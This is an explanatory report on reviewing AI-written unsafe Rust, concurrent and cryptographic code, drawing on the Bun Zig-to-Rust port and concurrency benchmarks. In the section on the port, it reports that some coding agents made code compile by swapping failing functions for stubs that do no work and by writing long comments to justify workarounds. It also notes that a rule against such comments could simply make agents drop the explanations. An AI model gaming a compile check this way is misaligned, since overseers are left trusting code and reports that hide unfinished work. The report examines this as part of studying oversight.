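# Overseeing AI-written code whose correctness no checker can verify

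## What is code that no checker can verify?

A checker is any tool that accepts or rejects code mechanically, such as a compiler, a static analyzer or a proof checker. Programmers rely on checkers for most of their confidence in software, and for most software this works well. But some code is correct only if certain conditions hold that none of the checkers in use establishes. Such code can compile, pass its tests and run for years while one of those conditions is false. The main cases are code that manages memory by hand, code in which several threads share data, and cryptographic code. Traditionally, the people who wrote such code were expected to know the conditions, and colleagues reviewed their changes with those conditions in mind. Coding agents, which are language models that read files, edit code and run commands in a loop until they mark a task done, now write so much of all three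 kinds of code that no person reads all of it.

### Invariants, undefined behavior and soundness

An invariant is a condition that must always hold for a piece of code to be correct, such as "this pointer refers to live memory" or "only the thread that holds the lock changes this counter".

In C, C++ and parts of Rust, breaking a memory invariant leads to undefined behavior, which means the language sets no limits on what the compiled program may do. *Miri* (Jung, Kimock and colleagues, 2026) gives a three-line example. The program creates an 8-bit integer without giving it a value, wrongly marks it as initialized, and then asserts that it is less than, equal to or greater than zero. Every integer meets that condition, yet when version 1.88 of the Rust compiler builds the program with optimizations on, the assertion fails. Moving the final print statement up one line makes the error disappear.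 Someone reading the source line by line would predict neither result. The paper also cites estimates that memory safety violations, all of which are undefined behavior, cause around 70% of critical security vulnerabilities.

Rust, a systems language used in Android and the Linux kernel, tries to contain this danger. In ordinary "safe" Rust, the compiler tracks the ownership of each value, the lifetime of each reference and the layout of data in memory, and it rejects any program that it cannot show follows the rules. This means it rejects some correct programs. To allow these, Rust has the unsafe block, a marked region in which the programmer, not the compiler, is responsible for certain memory operations, such as following a raw pointer or calling a function written in C. A whole function can also be marked unsafe, and its author must then document a safety contract, which lists the conditions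 callers must meet before using it. Library authors usually put unsafe code inside functions that anyone may call from safe Rust.

Such a function is only as good as its soundness. An interface is sound if no program using only safe code can cause undefined behavior through it. Xu (2025), in *A Trace-based Approach for Code Safety Analysis*, states the criterion formally. A safe function f is sound if and only if

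∀P : (P ⊉ UC ∧ f ∈ Callee(P)) ⇒ ¬(P ⇓ UB)

Here P ranges over programs that the compiler accepts, UC stands for unsafe code, Callee(P) is the set of functions that P calls, and P ⇓ UB means that P exhibits undefined behavior. The definition covers every program that calls f, has no unsafe code of its own, and calls only sound functions besides f. The function f is sound if none of these programs can reach undefined behavior, and unsound if even one can. Unsafe code is allowed inside f, but the other functions must be sound because otherwise they might cause the undefined behavior.

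A function is sound only if every permitted call to it is safe. *UnsafeChecker* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a function in the Rust library remoteprocess that copies raw bytes out of another process and returns them as a value of whatever type the caller names. This works when the caller asks for a single byte, but asking for a text string creates a second owner of heap memory that already has one, and the program eventually frees that memory twice. The function is therefore unsound even if nobody has ever asked it for a string.

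Xu uses his criteria to prove that undefined behavior can occur in a well-typed Rust program only if the program contains unsafe code and violates that code's safety contract. This helps assign blame, since a program written purely in safe Rust is never at fault. But the proof assumes that every unsafe function has a contract and that any caller who meets it is safe. Xu bases this assumption on good practice in projects like the Rust standard library, though plenty of code falls short of that practice.

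### Undecidable, out of the tools' reach, or unwritten

"No checker can verify this" has at least three meanings, and people tend to slide between them.

The mathematical limit comes from Rice's theorem, which dates from the early 1950s. A property of program behavior is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. The theorem states that no algorithm can decide a non-trivial property of input/output behavior correctly for all programs in a general-purpose language. In *Static Program Analysis*, Møller and Schwartzbach (2025) illustrate the idea with the question of whether a variable keeps the same value throughout a run. An analyzer that could always answer this would have to handle a program that sets x to 17, runs some arbitrary computation, and then sets x to 18. The variable stays at 17 exactly when the computation never finishes, so the analyzer would also solve the halting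 problem, which Turing proved impossible. Møller and Schwartzbach also show that even for programs that always halt, no analyzer can decide in every case whether the program may fail.

Rice's theorem rules out only a single algorithm that gives a correct yes or no for every program. It allows an analyzer that may answer "maybe". It also allows a type system, like safe Rust's, that accepts only programs written in a form that makes the property easy to establish, and so rejects some correct ones. People can still prove that a particular program is correct and have a machine check the proof, so the theorem is a poor reason for leaving any given unsafe block unverified.

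Much more often, the property is checkable but the tools in use do not check it. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (Momeu and Sen, 2026) describes a case in git2, the Rust wrapper around the C library libgit2. The C library's documentation forbids several threads from using its objects at the same time unless it states otherwise. The wrapper nevertheless declared one of its types safe to move to another thread, even though that type keeps using the repository it came from. This caused a data race, in which two threads access the same memory without synchronization and at least one of them writes. The paper's test program finishes without reporting a problem when run normally. ThreadSanitizer, a tool that detects data races, reported one in all ten runs. The tool already existed, but it needed a program that moved the object between threads to detect the race.

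Finally, a checker cannot verify code against a rule that nobody wrote down. Some rules apply to every program, such as staying within the bounds of an array, and these can be built into a tool. Others depend on a specification, a precise statement, readable by a checker, of what a program must guarantee. Without one, the checker has nothing to compare the code with. Prose documentation is a weak substitute. *KAPILOT* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that extracts safety requirements from the documentation of unsafe Rust functions, and reports that the descriptions are often incomplete, spread over several functions or merely implied. Rust's own rules are also incomplete, because the language has not yet stabilized its definition of undefined behavior (Jung, 2025, *What's "new" in Miri (and also, there's a Miri paper!)*). A program that passes every check today might therefore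 have undefined behavior under a future compiler.

Unsafe blocks mostly belong in the "out of the tools' reach" category. Their rules are well known (a pointer must be valid, aligned and not in conflicting use elsewhere), but tools can catch only many of the violations, seldom all. When a block calls into C, the rule is often also unwritten.

Concurrent code is similar to check for general errors, but harder to check against rules specific to one program. A data race is an error in any Rust program, so a tool can look for one without a specification, but threads can interleave in many orders and a test covers only a handful. The program-specific rules include which lock guards which field and which two updates other threads must never see separately, and programmers record them only in comments, if at all.

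Ordinary checks can verify only some properties of cryptographic code. A cipher usually has a public standard, and test values can catch wrong outputs. But comparing outputs can't show whether code is constant-time, meaning that its running time and memory accesses don't depend on secret data. Tools for checking this exist, but an ordinary build does not include them. Functional tests also miss the reuse of a nonce, a number that an encryption scheme may use only once with a given key, because a program that repeats one still encrypts and decrypts correctly. The rule against reuse applies for the whole life of the key, perhaps across restarts and several machines, and it rarely appears in the code in a form that a checker could read.

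### What each kind of tool establishes

Some tools reason about all executions of a program, while others observe only some of them. Sanitizers instrument a program to report certain errors when a run triggers them. Miri, a Rust interpreter, reports undefined behavior on the paths it executes. Model checkers, such as Kani for Rust, systematically explore a program's possible states or thread orderings, usually up to a bound.

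| Checker | What a clean result establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rust compiler | Safe code follows the ownership, borrowing and type rules in every execution | Unsafe operations; whether a wrapper's types fit the code beneath |
| Static analyzer | The tool found no instance of the errors it models | Errors outside its model; for the tool of Yin and colleagues, data races and foreign code among others |
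| Sanitizer | These runs did not trigger the errors it watches for | Every other run; Rust's aliasing rules and the validity of values |
| Miri | This execution had no undefined behavior that today's compiler can act on | Other inputs and thread orders; code in C |
| Bounded model checker | No execution within the bound violates the checked properties | Anything beyond the bound; for Kani, concurrency |
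| Proof checker | The code meets its specification in every execution the proof covers | Whatever the specification omits; code outside the proof |

A clean result from a static analyzer is limited evidence that code is correct, because the analyzer can miss bugs. Yin and colleagues tested their analyzer on 46 published vulnerabilities containing 53 bugs. It found 36 of the bugs (67.9%), more than the rival tools they tried, but missed the other 17. Of its alerts, 51.6% were correct and the rest were false alarms.

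Miri's reports are far more reliable, but it is much slower and cannot run some code. Jung and colleagues measured a slowdown of roughly 3,000 to 7,000 times on a small benchmark, compared with less than tenfold for sanitizers. They also ran the test suites of 59,136 Rust libraries under Miri. About half passed, 7.8% showed undefined behavior, and 21.7% stopped at an operation that Miri does not support, typically a call into a C library. *A Study of Undefined Behavior Across Foreign Function Boundaries in Rust Libraries* (McCormack et al., 2024) combined Miri with an interpreter that can execute the foreign code, and found 46 instances of undefined or undesired behavior in 37 libraries.

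Even where Miri can run everything, what it catches depends on the code people give it to run. *Yuga* (2023), a paper on bugs in Rust's lifetime annotations, planted 27 such bugs and ran Miri on each. Miri caught all 27 when it was given code that exploited the bug, and none when it wasn't. For concurrent programs, the result also depends on chance, because Miri picks one thread ordering per run. In Jung and colleagues' examples, it found a simple data race in around 90% of randomized runs, an error in memory ordering in around 25%, and a real bug in a standard library lock in about 5%.

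Model checkers search exhaustively rather than by chance, but only within a limit that somebody has to choose. Wang and colleagues show this with strlen, a function that finds the length of a text string by looking for the zero byte at its end. A person or an AI model writes the contract (roughly, the pointer must lead to readable memory that contains a zero byte) and a small program, the harness, that calls the function on an arbitrary array of 32 bytes. The model checker Kani then checks every possible content of that array, but no longer arrays. Only proof removes the limit, but it takes effort and relies on assumptions of its own.

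All of these tools except the compiler and the static analyzer need someone to supply the test, harness or specification, and that person must have thought of the misuse beforehand.

### A use-after-free without an unsafe block

Momeu and Sen, who used agents to audit Rust wrappers around C code, open their paper with a bug that shows how this goes wrong. The ssh2 library lets Rust programs use libssh2, a C library for the SSH remote-login protocol. Its function auth_methods queries a server for the login methods it accepts and returns them as text. In version 0.9.7, a program can call auth_methods twice and then print the text from the first call. The print statement reads freed memory. The program has no unsafe block, and its first line makes the compiler reject any.

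The cause lies in libssh2's source code. The C function stores the server's answer in a buffer that belongs to the session and returns a pointer into that buffer. The next call starts by freeing any old buffer the session still holds, which leaves any earlier result pointing to freed memory.

The Rust wrapper's types tie the returned text to the session, so the compiler ensures that the text does not outlive the session. This guarantee is too weak, because the text must not outlive the next call either. The compiler would have rejected the second call if the wrapper's author had declared that auth_methods needs exclusive access to the session for as long as the result is in use. Returning a copy of the text would also have solved the problem.

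The author could not have learned the whole rule from the libssh2 manual. The page for the function describes the list as "internally managed by libssh2", from which a careful reader can learn not to free the buffer, but not when the library will. Programmers have missed even the part of the rule that is in the manual. In 2009 a user called piopawlu reported, in *Static buffer is freed when using ssh2_auth_none, causing memory corruption*, that the PHP wrapper freed this buffer itself. The other wrapper instead held on to it for too long. An entry on the ssh2-rs issue tracker suggests linking the Rust documentation to that of the underlying C functions, but that would not have helped here.

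The other checkers do little better than the compiler. Miri does not execute the C code, and static analyzers for Rust rarely model the foreign library. AddressSanitizer, which watches for invalid memory accesses, can catch bugs of this type if the developers instrument the C library too, but only during a run that makes two calls and then accesses the first result. A developer writing an ordinary test would have no reason to do that. In Xu's terms, the wrapper violated the safety contract of a function it called, but the full contract existed only in the behavior of a few lines of C.

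People wrote all of this code. The C file carries the names of Sara Golemon, Mikhail Gusarov and Daniel Stenberg, and the Rust wrapper is in a repository under a programmer's personal account. Unwritten invariants were causing bugs long before coding agents existed.

### What changes when an agent is the author

One change is quantity. Agents already generate Rust wrappers for C libraries, and CRUSTIFY, which Momeu and Sen extended for their audits, began as a tool for doing so. Every wrapper function that returns a pointer into C memory requires the same decision that went wrong in auth_methods. An agent can make hundreds of these decisions, all of which compile, in the time a maintainer needs to check a few.

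The other change is that it can be harder for a reviewer to find out what the author was thinking. Somebody puzzled by a line in libssh2 can try asking the person who wrote it what they believed about the buffer. An agent's session ends when the agent considers the task done, leaving the code, the agent's own account of the work, and perhaps a transcript, which may not include its reasoning. In Momeu and Sen's study, the transcripts of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open model, included its reasoning, while those of Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model, did not. A reviewer can ask a new session of the same model, but without a record of the earlier reasoning, that session has to work out the answer from the code, like any other reader.

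This is partly a difference of degree, since human authors also forget things or become unreachable. But whoever wrote the line that frees libssh2's old buffer presumably knew that freeing it would invalidate earlier results. A reviewer of agent-written code cannot assume that anyone ever had such knowledge, and may have to work out the invariant before checking whether the code respects it.

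## How often do agents break memory-safety rules in unsafe code?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a rate of undefined behavior per unsafe block for any model, or a comparison with human programmers doing the same work. The best public evidence comes from one very large project. In May 2026, agents running Anthropic's Claude translated Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside the browser, from the language Zig into Rust in eleven days. One day after the new code replaced the old, a user showed that a program with no unsafe code of its own could read freed memory through one of Bun's types.

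*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives the main account. Jarred Sumner founded Bun and now works at Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025. He used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for much of the port to Rust, and he discloses all of this at the top of his post. Most figures on the port therefore come from Anthropic and describe its own model. Outsiders can check some of them because Bun's source code and commit history are public.

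### Why Bun left Zig

In Zig, as in C, the programmer has to free memory, and Zig has no keyword like Rust's `unsafe` to mark dangerous operations. JavaScript has a garbage collector, which frees objects once nothing refers to them. Bun has to handle both manually freed and garbage-collected memory, often in the same function.

Sumner lists bugs that the team fixed in Bun 1.3.14, the last version written in Zig. In one, a program could reset a compression stream while a background thread was still writing through it, and the thread kept using freed memory. In another, Bun recorded where a network message's data was stored and then ran the user's JavaScript, which could make that location invalid before Bun sent the message. Such bugs kept appearing even though the team already ran its tests under AddressSanitizer on every commit.

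Sumner argues for Rust because many of these mistakes do not compile in safe Rust, and because Rust frees memory automatically when its owner goes out of scope, so programmers don't have to remember to free it in every error path. This holds for memory that Rust owns, but much of Bun's memory belongs to JavaScriptCore, Safari's C++ JavaScript engine, which Bun embeds. JavaScriptCore's garbage collector finds live objects partly by scanning the stack for pointers to them. If a Rust function keeps its only pointer to an object somewhere other than the stack, the collector can free the object while the function is still running, and the Rust compiler doesn't check for this.

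### Eleven days in May

The Zig code had 535,496 lines, excluding comments, in 1,448 files. Sumner wanted a mechanical translation that kept the architecture and changed as little behavior as possible, even if the result didn't look like ordinary Rust at first.

He first spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide that matched Zig patterns to Rust ones. Gergely quotes some of its rules in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* One rule barred agents from using raw pointers merely to silence the compiler's borrowing checks, and required them to leave a note wherever they had rearranged code to satisfy those checks. Agents then went through every field of every data structure in the program and proposed how long the memory behind it had to stay valid. Two more agents reviewed each proposal, and the results went into a table for the translating agents to consult.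 The table, which agents had worked out from the code, was probably the closest Bun had ever come to a written list of its memory invariants.

For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others reviewed it, and another applied their corrections. At the peak, about 64 agents ran at once and produced 1,300 lines a minute. None of the code worked at first. Once the agents had sorted out circular dependencies between the parts, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which they divided up. They then worked on the test suite, which is written in TypeScript and could run unchanged against the Rust version. On Linux, it makes almost 1.4 million checks. On May 14 the suite passed on all six platforms. Sumner says no tests were skipped or deleted, and he merged just over a million added lines. The model usage cost about $165,000 at the prices Anthropic charges customers. He thinks the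 same job would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year.

Sumner read much of the Rust alongside the Zig, but he could not read all of it. He mostly checked that the reviewing agents were catching discrepancies. He says each reviewer works in a separate session, sees the change but none of the reasoning behind it, and is told to assume the code is wrong.

The reviewers caught one bug in how Bun closes the pipes it uses to communicate with programs it starts. On some code paths, Bun closes these pipes with libuv, a C library for asynchronous input and output. The new code held the pipe in a Box, Rust's type for heap memory with a single owner, and called libuv to close it. libuv keeps the pointer until the next turn of its event loop, then calls a function in Bun that frees the memory. But Rust frees a Box as soon as it goes out of scope, which here happened at the end of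 the same block, before that function ran. libuv would have been left with a pointer to freed memory, and Bun's function would then have freed that memory a second time. The compiler reported no problem. The fix was to give up ownership of the Box so that Rust would never free it automatically.

Rust's automatic cleanup, which had attracted Sumner to the language, caused this bug. Zig has no such cleanup, so a faithful translation of a correct Zig line could be wrong in Rust. Sumner presents the bug as one of many errors that the reviewers caught before the merge, but he does not report how many they missed.

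### Reading freed memory from safe code

On May 15 somebody opened issue 30719 in Bun's GitHub repository, complaining that the code "fails even the most basic miri checks" and allows undefined behavior in safe Rust. The complaint concerned PathString, a type that Bun uses for file paths. To save memory, a PathString holds only the address and length of the path's text, which is stored somewhere else.

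Random Chaos' *Bun's Rust rewrite ships undefined behavior, fails basic Miri checks* outlines the program that came with the report. It does the following:

1. It puts some text in a buffer on the heap.
2. It passes a reference to that buffer to PathString's init function, which keeps the address and length.
3. It frees the buffer. Normally the compiler would refuse this while a reference is still in use, but nothing in PathString's type records that it depends on the buffer, so the compiler accepts it.
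4. It asks the PathString for its text. An unsafe block inside the slice function builds a new reference from the stored address and length. The reference points to freed memory, and Miri reports undefined behavior.

The program itself contains no unsafe code, so the interface was unsound by the definition given earlier. Its types tied the text to the PathString, but the text depended on the buffer. The mistake resembles the one in the ssh2 wrapper, where the types tied the text to the session even though it could only last until the next call.

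The team's fix, pull request 30728, marked init as unsafe and documented a safety contract that requires the buffer to outlive the PathString. This warns callers of the requirement, but the compiler still does not check that they meet it. Each of the about 70 calls has to be in an unsafe block, which makes the caller responsible for the buffer's lifetime. Recording the lifetime in the type, as PathString<'a>, would have let the compiler check every use. But the team would have had to change the data structures that contain a PathString, and the structures that contain those, across a program that agents had only just got working.

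Sumner does not discuss why two reviewers let the original version of PathString through. It probably passed because, during the translation, the reviewers were mainly checking whether the Rust matched the Zig, which it did. Zig has no safe subset, so comparing the two versions would not have led them to ask whether the Rust was sound.

### Inherited flaws and new ones

Defenders of the port had two replies. One was that running Miri before the merge would not necessarily have exposed the flaw, because somebody first had to think of freeing the buffer early and write a program that did so. That is right, as the planted bugs in the *Yuga* paper showed, and the Rust developers warn in Miri's documentation that it cannot ensure that code is sound. So the title of the complaint was a little unfair. The person who filed it had found the flaw by thinking about the interface, and running Miri then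 confirmed it.

The reply does not account for a test already in the repository, which another programmer pointed out broke one of Rust's aliasing rules. The test created a mutable reference to an object, took pointers from it, and then created a second mutable reference to the same object. Under Rust's rules, the second reference invalidates the earlier pointers, so using them again is undefined behavior. Finding the error would have required only running that test under Miri. The defect is small because the code under test did not seem to be in use anywhere.

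The other reply was that most of the unsafe code came from the Zig design. Sumner had asked for a faithful copy, so the copy kept the original's hazards, but at least they were now visible. This is a fair defense of much of the code, but a weaker one of PathString. In Zig, every caller has to know how long the buffer lives, and perhaps every caller in Bun did. In Rust, a function not marked `unsafe` is supposed to be safe to call without knowing that. The agents introduced this false assurance during the translation. The aliasing error was also new, since Zig allows some uses of pointers that Rust does not.

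*GC fixes, resolver hardening, and CI guardrails* (2026), a digest of 18 commits from early June, describes a later day of fixes for use-after-free, aliasing and lifetime bugs. In the code that prints CSS, the team replaced erased lifetimes with real ones, which it had not done for PathString. Another fix kept JavaScript objects on the stack while Bun assembled a combined error, so that the garbage collector could find them. Rust's compiler could not have flagged the need for that fix. The digest does not distinguish old flaws from new ones.

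### What 13,000 unsafe keywords mean

A week after the merge, Bun's AI-generated *Rust codebase audit* (2026) counted 13,365 unsafe blocks. It attributed two-thirds of them to performance, the Zig port and the boundary with C code, and concluded that most could be removed. By July 8, Sumner counted about 13,000 unsafe keywords, covering about 27,000 of 780,000 lines. The total had barely changed in seven weeks, though he expected it to fall as the team refactored.

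In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen takes the 27,000 lines marked unsafe as a sign that the rewrite failed to deliver the memory safety that motivated it. He is a developer who had moved all his work to Bun and was losing patience with it. The number is large, but he is comparing it with what Rust could offer. It is an improvement over Zig, where a memory error could be on almost any line, because a reviewer at least knows where to start.

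How much of an improvement this is depends on whether the functions around those lines are sound. Sumner notes that 78% of the blocks are a single line, typically a pointer that came from C++ or one call into a C library. Such a block is quick to read but may be very hard to judge, because whether a pointer is still valid depends on what the rest of the program has done with the memory, and the line that uses the pointer seldom shows this. In PathString, the unsafe operation was routine. The error was in the types of the ordinary-looking functions around it, which a count of unsafe lines leaves out.

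### What the tests missed

By July the team had fixed all 19 known regressions, meaning things that had worked in the Zig version but broke in the port. According to Sumner, most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

The clearest example is an assertion, a line that checks a condition the programmer expects to be true. In Zig, assert is an ordinary function, so the code inside its parentheses runs in every build. The agents translated it as Rust's debug_assert!, which looks equivalent side by side, but release builds omit it and everything inside it. One of these assertions contained a call that added a file to the development server's list of files to reload. Live reloading worked in debug builds but broke for some React projects in release builds because the call was missing.

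In another case, Bun had to treat a sequence of bytes as 16-bit units. The Zig code ignored a leftover byte at the end. The Rust library function that replaced it stops the program if there is one, so reading certain malformed text files crashed Bun.

None of the regressions that Sumner describes in detail is undefined behavior, so the count of 19 is a poor guide to how often the agents broke memory-safety rules. Users tend to notice and report functional bugs, such as a page that stops reloading, but an unsound function can go unnoticed for years.

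Kelley (2026) raises a sharper objection in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, asking why a test suite that missed so many bugs in Zig should be good enough for a million lines of unreviewed Rust. Kelley created Zig and had fallen out with the Bun team over its programming practices, so he is hardly neutral, but he is right about memory safety. The full suite passed with the PathString flaw in place, and it had passed for years with use-after-free bugs in the Zig code. The suite is better evidence that the port does what the original did, which was what Sumner mainly needed from it. The Rust version had also been through the Rust compiler, which checks a good deal that Zig's does not.

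Kelley also thinks the language was never the problem. He argues that other Zig projects, such as the database TigerBeetle, have fewer bugs because their developers put in the time to find them, and that Bun's developers did not. He and Sumner disagree about whether the team was fuzzing Bun's Zig version, that is, running it on automatically generated inputs to provoke crashes. Sumner writes that the team had been fuzzing it around the clock, while Kelley writes that the whole team told him on calls that they were not fuzzing anything. Neither gives evidence that would settle it.

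### A placeholder and a rule about comments

One regression began with a placeholder value that an agent had left in the code. Bun keeps long file names in a global list, and when the main list is full, further names go into overflow blocks. In Zig, each block held 2,048 names. The agent that translated this part wrote 64 instead, with a comment calling this "a nonzero stand-in" until a later phase of the port supplied the proper value.

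Nobody replaced it before the merge. The change cut the number of names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects ran into the limit. This triggered an off-by-one error at the end of the table of blocks, a mistake the agents had copied from the Zig code. Rust checks array bounds in release builds, so Bun stopped with an error. The Zig builds for macOS and Linux had these checks turned off and would have written past the end of the array, but only for a project with over eight million names.

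The agent had accurately disclosed what it left undone in a comment in the right place, but this made no difference. Compilers ignore comments, the test suite evidently never used that many file names, and nobody acted on the comment among a million new lines of code.

The other episode happened while the agents were clearing compiler errors. Sumner had told them to get every part of the program to compile, and some did so by replacing failing functions with stubs, which compile but don't do the work. He also noticed "suspiciously long explanatory comments" defending workarounds. He added a rule telling the reviewing agents to reject and fix the code if a workaround needed a paragraph to justify it. He reports that both habits stopped within a few hours.

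The rule is sensible, and many human reviewers apply something like it. But long comments were also one of the signs that had alerted Sumner to the workarounds. Under the rule, an agent with a doubtful workaround could either fix the code or leave out the explanation, and the number of long comments would fall either way. Sumner does not report a check that would distinguish the two. This matters more for unsafe code, because Rust programmers customarily write a comment on each unsafe block explaining why it is allowed, and an honest explanation is sometimes long.

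### From merge to release

Checking continued after the merge. By July 8 the team had completed 11 rounds of security review with Claude Code Security, an Anthropic tool, and had addressed the findings, though Sumner does not give their number or severity. Fuzzers now ran constantly on every parser in Bun, and after 100 billion executions they had led to around 15 pull requests, which Claude wrote and people reviewed. Miri ran on what Sumner calls a growing chunk of the code, but it cannot cover all of it because it does not support networking and cannot execute the C++ engine, and much of what Bun does involves one or the other. Parsers are easier to test because they take text and return a data structure. But most of the bugs that led Bun to leave Zig were in code where Bun's own memory interacts with objects managed by JavaScript.

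Meanwhile, the amount of code awaiting review kept growing. In *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, software developer Lockwood (2026) found that open pull requests from robobun, the account that submits Claude's work, rose from 1,277 on July 9 to 2,475 on July 27, a net increase of about 67 a day. Lockwood also doubts that $165,000 covers the cost of the port, since it leaves out the test servers and all the work after the merge. His estimate of nearly $800,000 assumes that spending continued at $10,000 a day, which is a guess. But his complaint is reasonable, because the $165,000 covers only the eleven days before the merge, and the port was not ready to release at that point.

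By mid-August, Piirainen had found more than 5,000 open pull requests. Piirainen also lists the release dates the team announced and missed, starting with July 7. In a month, robobun had made 15,800 commits and Sumner 790, and Piirainen quotes Sumner as saying that most pull requests now come from "Claude prompting Claude". At that rate, no person can have read most of the changes to Bun, including those to its unsafe code.

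Bun 1.4, the first stable release in Rust, came out on August 20. The announcement, *Bun 1.4* (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026), reports over 2,900 fixed issues and lower memory use. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, remarked that it played down the rewrite. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had already been running on the Rust code since June 17, and Sumner writes that barely anyone noticed. Willison found the unreleased Bun version number in his own copy of Claude Code in July. The database company Prisma, another early user, had met a memory leak and a connection pool that stopped working after a pause. Prisma tested the Rust version against the same failures, and Sumner quotes its engineer Alexey Orlenko as saying that it handled them perfectly.

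The release seems to have gone reasonably well. Bun fixed 202 issues in version 1.4.1. *Bun v1.4.2* (dylan, 2026) lists repairs to two regressions, a rare crash in the just-in-time compiler and a garbage-collector crash on some Linux systems. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) reports another 166 fixed issues in October. These totals mix old bugs with new ones, so they can't be used to judge the port. *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier* (Allam, 2026) describes moving a commercial service entirely onto version 1.4.4 at the end of October. That version included fixes from Bun's security advisories that month, one of them for a flaw in the code that decodes Brotli, a compression format. The same flaw affected Node.js and several Python packages (The Hacker News, *Brotli Decoder Flaw Behind Node.js RCE Also Affects Bun, Python and Other*, 2026), so it isn't evidence about the agents' work.

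A few months in production without problems is good evidence that the port works, but weaker evidence that it has no undefined behavior, which often does no visible harm until a compiler update exposes it or an attacker exploits it.

### Why Bun does not yield an error rate

Bun's numbers don't give a rate, because the number of unsafe blocks is known but nobody has tried to establish how many of them break a rule. PathString, one unsound interface with about 70 callers, could count as one error, or as several if some of those callers really did free their buffers too early. The June fixes add more errors, of uncertain origin. Sumner's comparison of the old and new versions doesn't give a rate either. He counts 128 bugs that version 1.4 fixes and 19 regressions, but the team had nearly two months after the merge to increase the first number, and neither number is limited to memory errors.

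There is no good human figure to compare it with. The closest is the 7.8% from Jung and colleagues' Miri runs, but that is a share of libraries, regardless of how much unsafe code each contains, and it includes only errors that the tests triggered. Bun's earlier version, written in Zig, is not a fair comparison because Zig has different rules. People also write unsound wrappers, as the ssh2 and git2 bugs show.

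Even a reliable rate for Bun might not carry over to other projects. Bun had an unreleased model, a very large test suite and a founder who knew the code and watched the agents for most of the eleven days. Gergely lists such a test suite and such a founder among the conditions for repeating the result, and most projects have neither. But the agents were copying a program full of raw pointers, and they would presumably need far fewer unsafe blocks if they wrote the same program in Rust from scratch.

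## How often do agents make concurrency errors?

Researchers have published some error rates for concurrent code, unlike for unsafe Rust, but these come from small exercises and mostly from models released in 2025. In the most careful test, GPT-5 wrote correct programs for 77% of textbook concurrency problems on the first attempt, and a model checker reported a deadlock or data race in up to 7% of its programs. A newer test of agents that can run their own code found fewer such errors, but it would probably miss errors that appear only occasionally.

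### Why a passing test says little

Suppose two threads each carry out ten steps. Each thread's own steps stay in order, but the machine can switch between the threads at any point. The ordering depends only on which 10 of the 20 places go to the first thread, so one run of a test tries one of 20!/(10! × 10!) = 184,756 possible orderings.

Suppose both threads add one to a shared counter that starts at 0. The addition may be a single line of source code, but the processor typically reads the counter, adds one and writes the result back. The counter ends at 2 if one thread finishes before the other starts. If both read 0 before either writes, both write 1 and one update is lost. The three steps in each thread can interleave in 20 ways, and only two of those give the right answer.

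A test can easily miss the mistake because the orderings are far from equally likely. The three steps take a few nanoseconds, but starting a thread takes thousands of times as long, so the first thread has usually finished before the second begins.

*Mizzle* (Moine, Westrick and Tassarotti, 2026) gives a more realistic example, a stack that several threads share. To push a value, a thread reads the current list, builds a longer one and installs it with a compare-and-set, which replaces the stack's list only if it is still the one the thread expects. The buggy version reads the stack again just before the compare-and-set and uses the result as the expected list. If another thread pushes a value between the two reads, the comparison can still succeed, and the new list overwrites that push. On an eight-core machine, a test with two threads often needs more than a thousand runs to fail.

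Race detectors depend less on luck. *XRust* (2026) explains that ThreadSanitizer checks whether any synchronization orders the two memory accesses, so it can detect a race even if the bad outcome doesn't happen during the run. This is why it caught the git2 race every time.

But a program can be free of data races and still be wrong. *Find Bugs in Concurrent Programs* (Li, 2025) gives an example in which two threads each withdraw 100 from a balance of 100 after checking that the money is there. Both can pass the check before either withdraws. If a programmer takes a lock for the check, releases it, and takes it again for the withdrawal, the data race is gone but the balance can still fall to −100. ThreadSanitizer reports nothing, because it can't detect that the check and the withdrawal need to happen as one step.

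Locks can also cause deadlock, where threads wait for each other forever. If one thread holds lock A and needs B, while another holds B and needs A, neither can continue. Safe Rust prevents data races but not deadlocks.

A real program can have even more outcomes than the 184,756 orderings allow, because compilers and processors reorder memory operations for speed. One thread may write a message and then set a flag to mark it ready, but another thread may see the flag and still read the old message. Programmers have to state in the code which operations other threads must see in order. Intel and AMD processors reorder less than ARM ones, so a program that lacks such a statement may work on a developer's desktop and fail on a phone.

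### Textbook problems with a model checker as judge

In *CONCUR*, Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) use a model checker so that the result does not depend on which thread ordering a test happens to hit. They took 43 problems from the textbook *Java Concurrency in Practice*, had Gemini write variations, and kept the 72 they judged sound, for a total of 115 problems. They then asked 23 models to solve each problem in a single Java file, with limits on the number of threads and loop iterations. A program passes if it compiles and the model checker, Java Pathfinder, finds no error in the thread orderings it explores. The models could not compile or run code, so this is a test of models rather than agents.

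| Model | Correct at first attempt | Correct in at least one of three | Did not compile | Deadlock | Data race | Uncaught exception | Checker stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.4% | 91.3% | 2 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.8% | 79.1% | 1 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.1% | 73.9% | 0 | 6 | 5 | 14 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 60.0% | 82.6% | 11 | 1 | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.6% | 61.7% | 41 | 0 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
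| Qwen3 32B | 46.1% | 65.2% | 28 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 16 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.6% | 12.2% | 103 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The error counts are out of 115 first attempts. The weakest models fail mostly because their Java doesn't compile, which an agent with a compiler could often fix. Deadlocks and data races are more relevant here. GPT-5 has 8 of these errors, Claude Opus 4.1 has 12 and Gemini 3 Pro has 11, or roughly 7% to 10% of programs. GPT-4o, which is more than a year older than GPT-5, also has 8. The counts are incomplete, though. GPT-5 failed 26 problems but has only 22 listed errors, and 16 of GPT-4o's failures have no listed cause.

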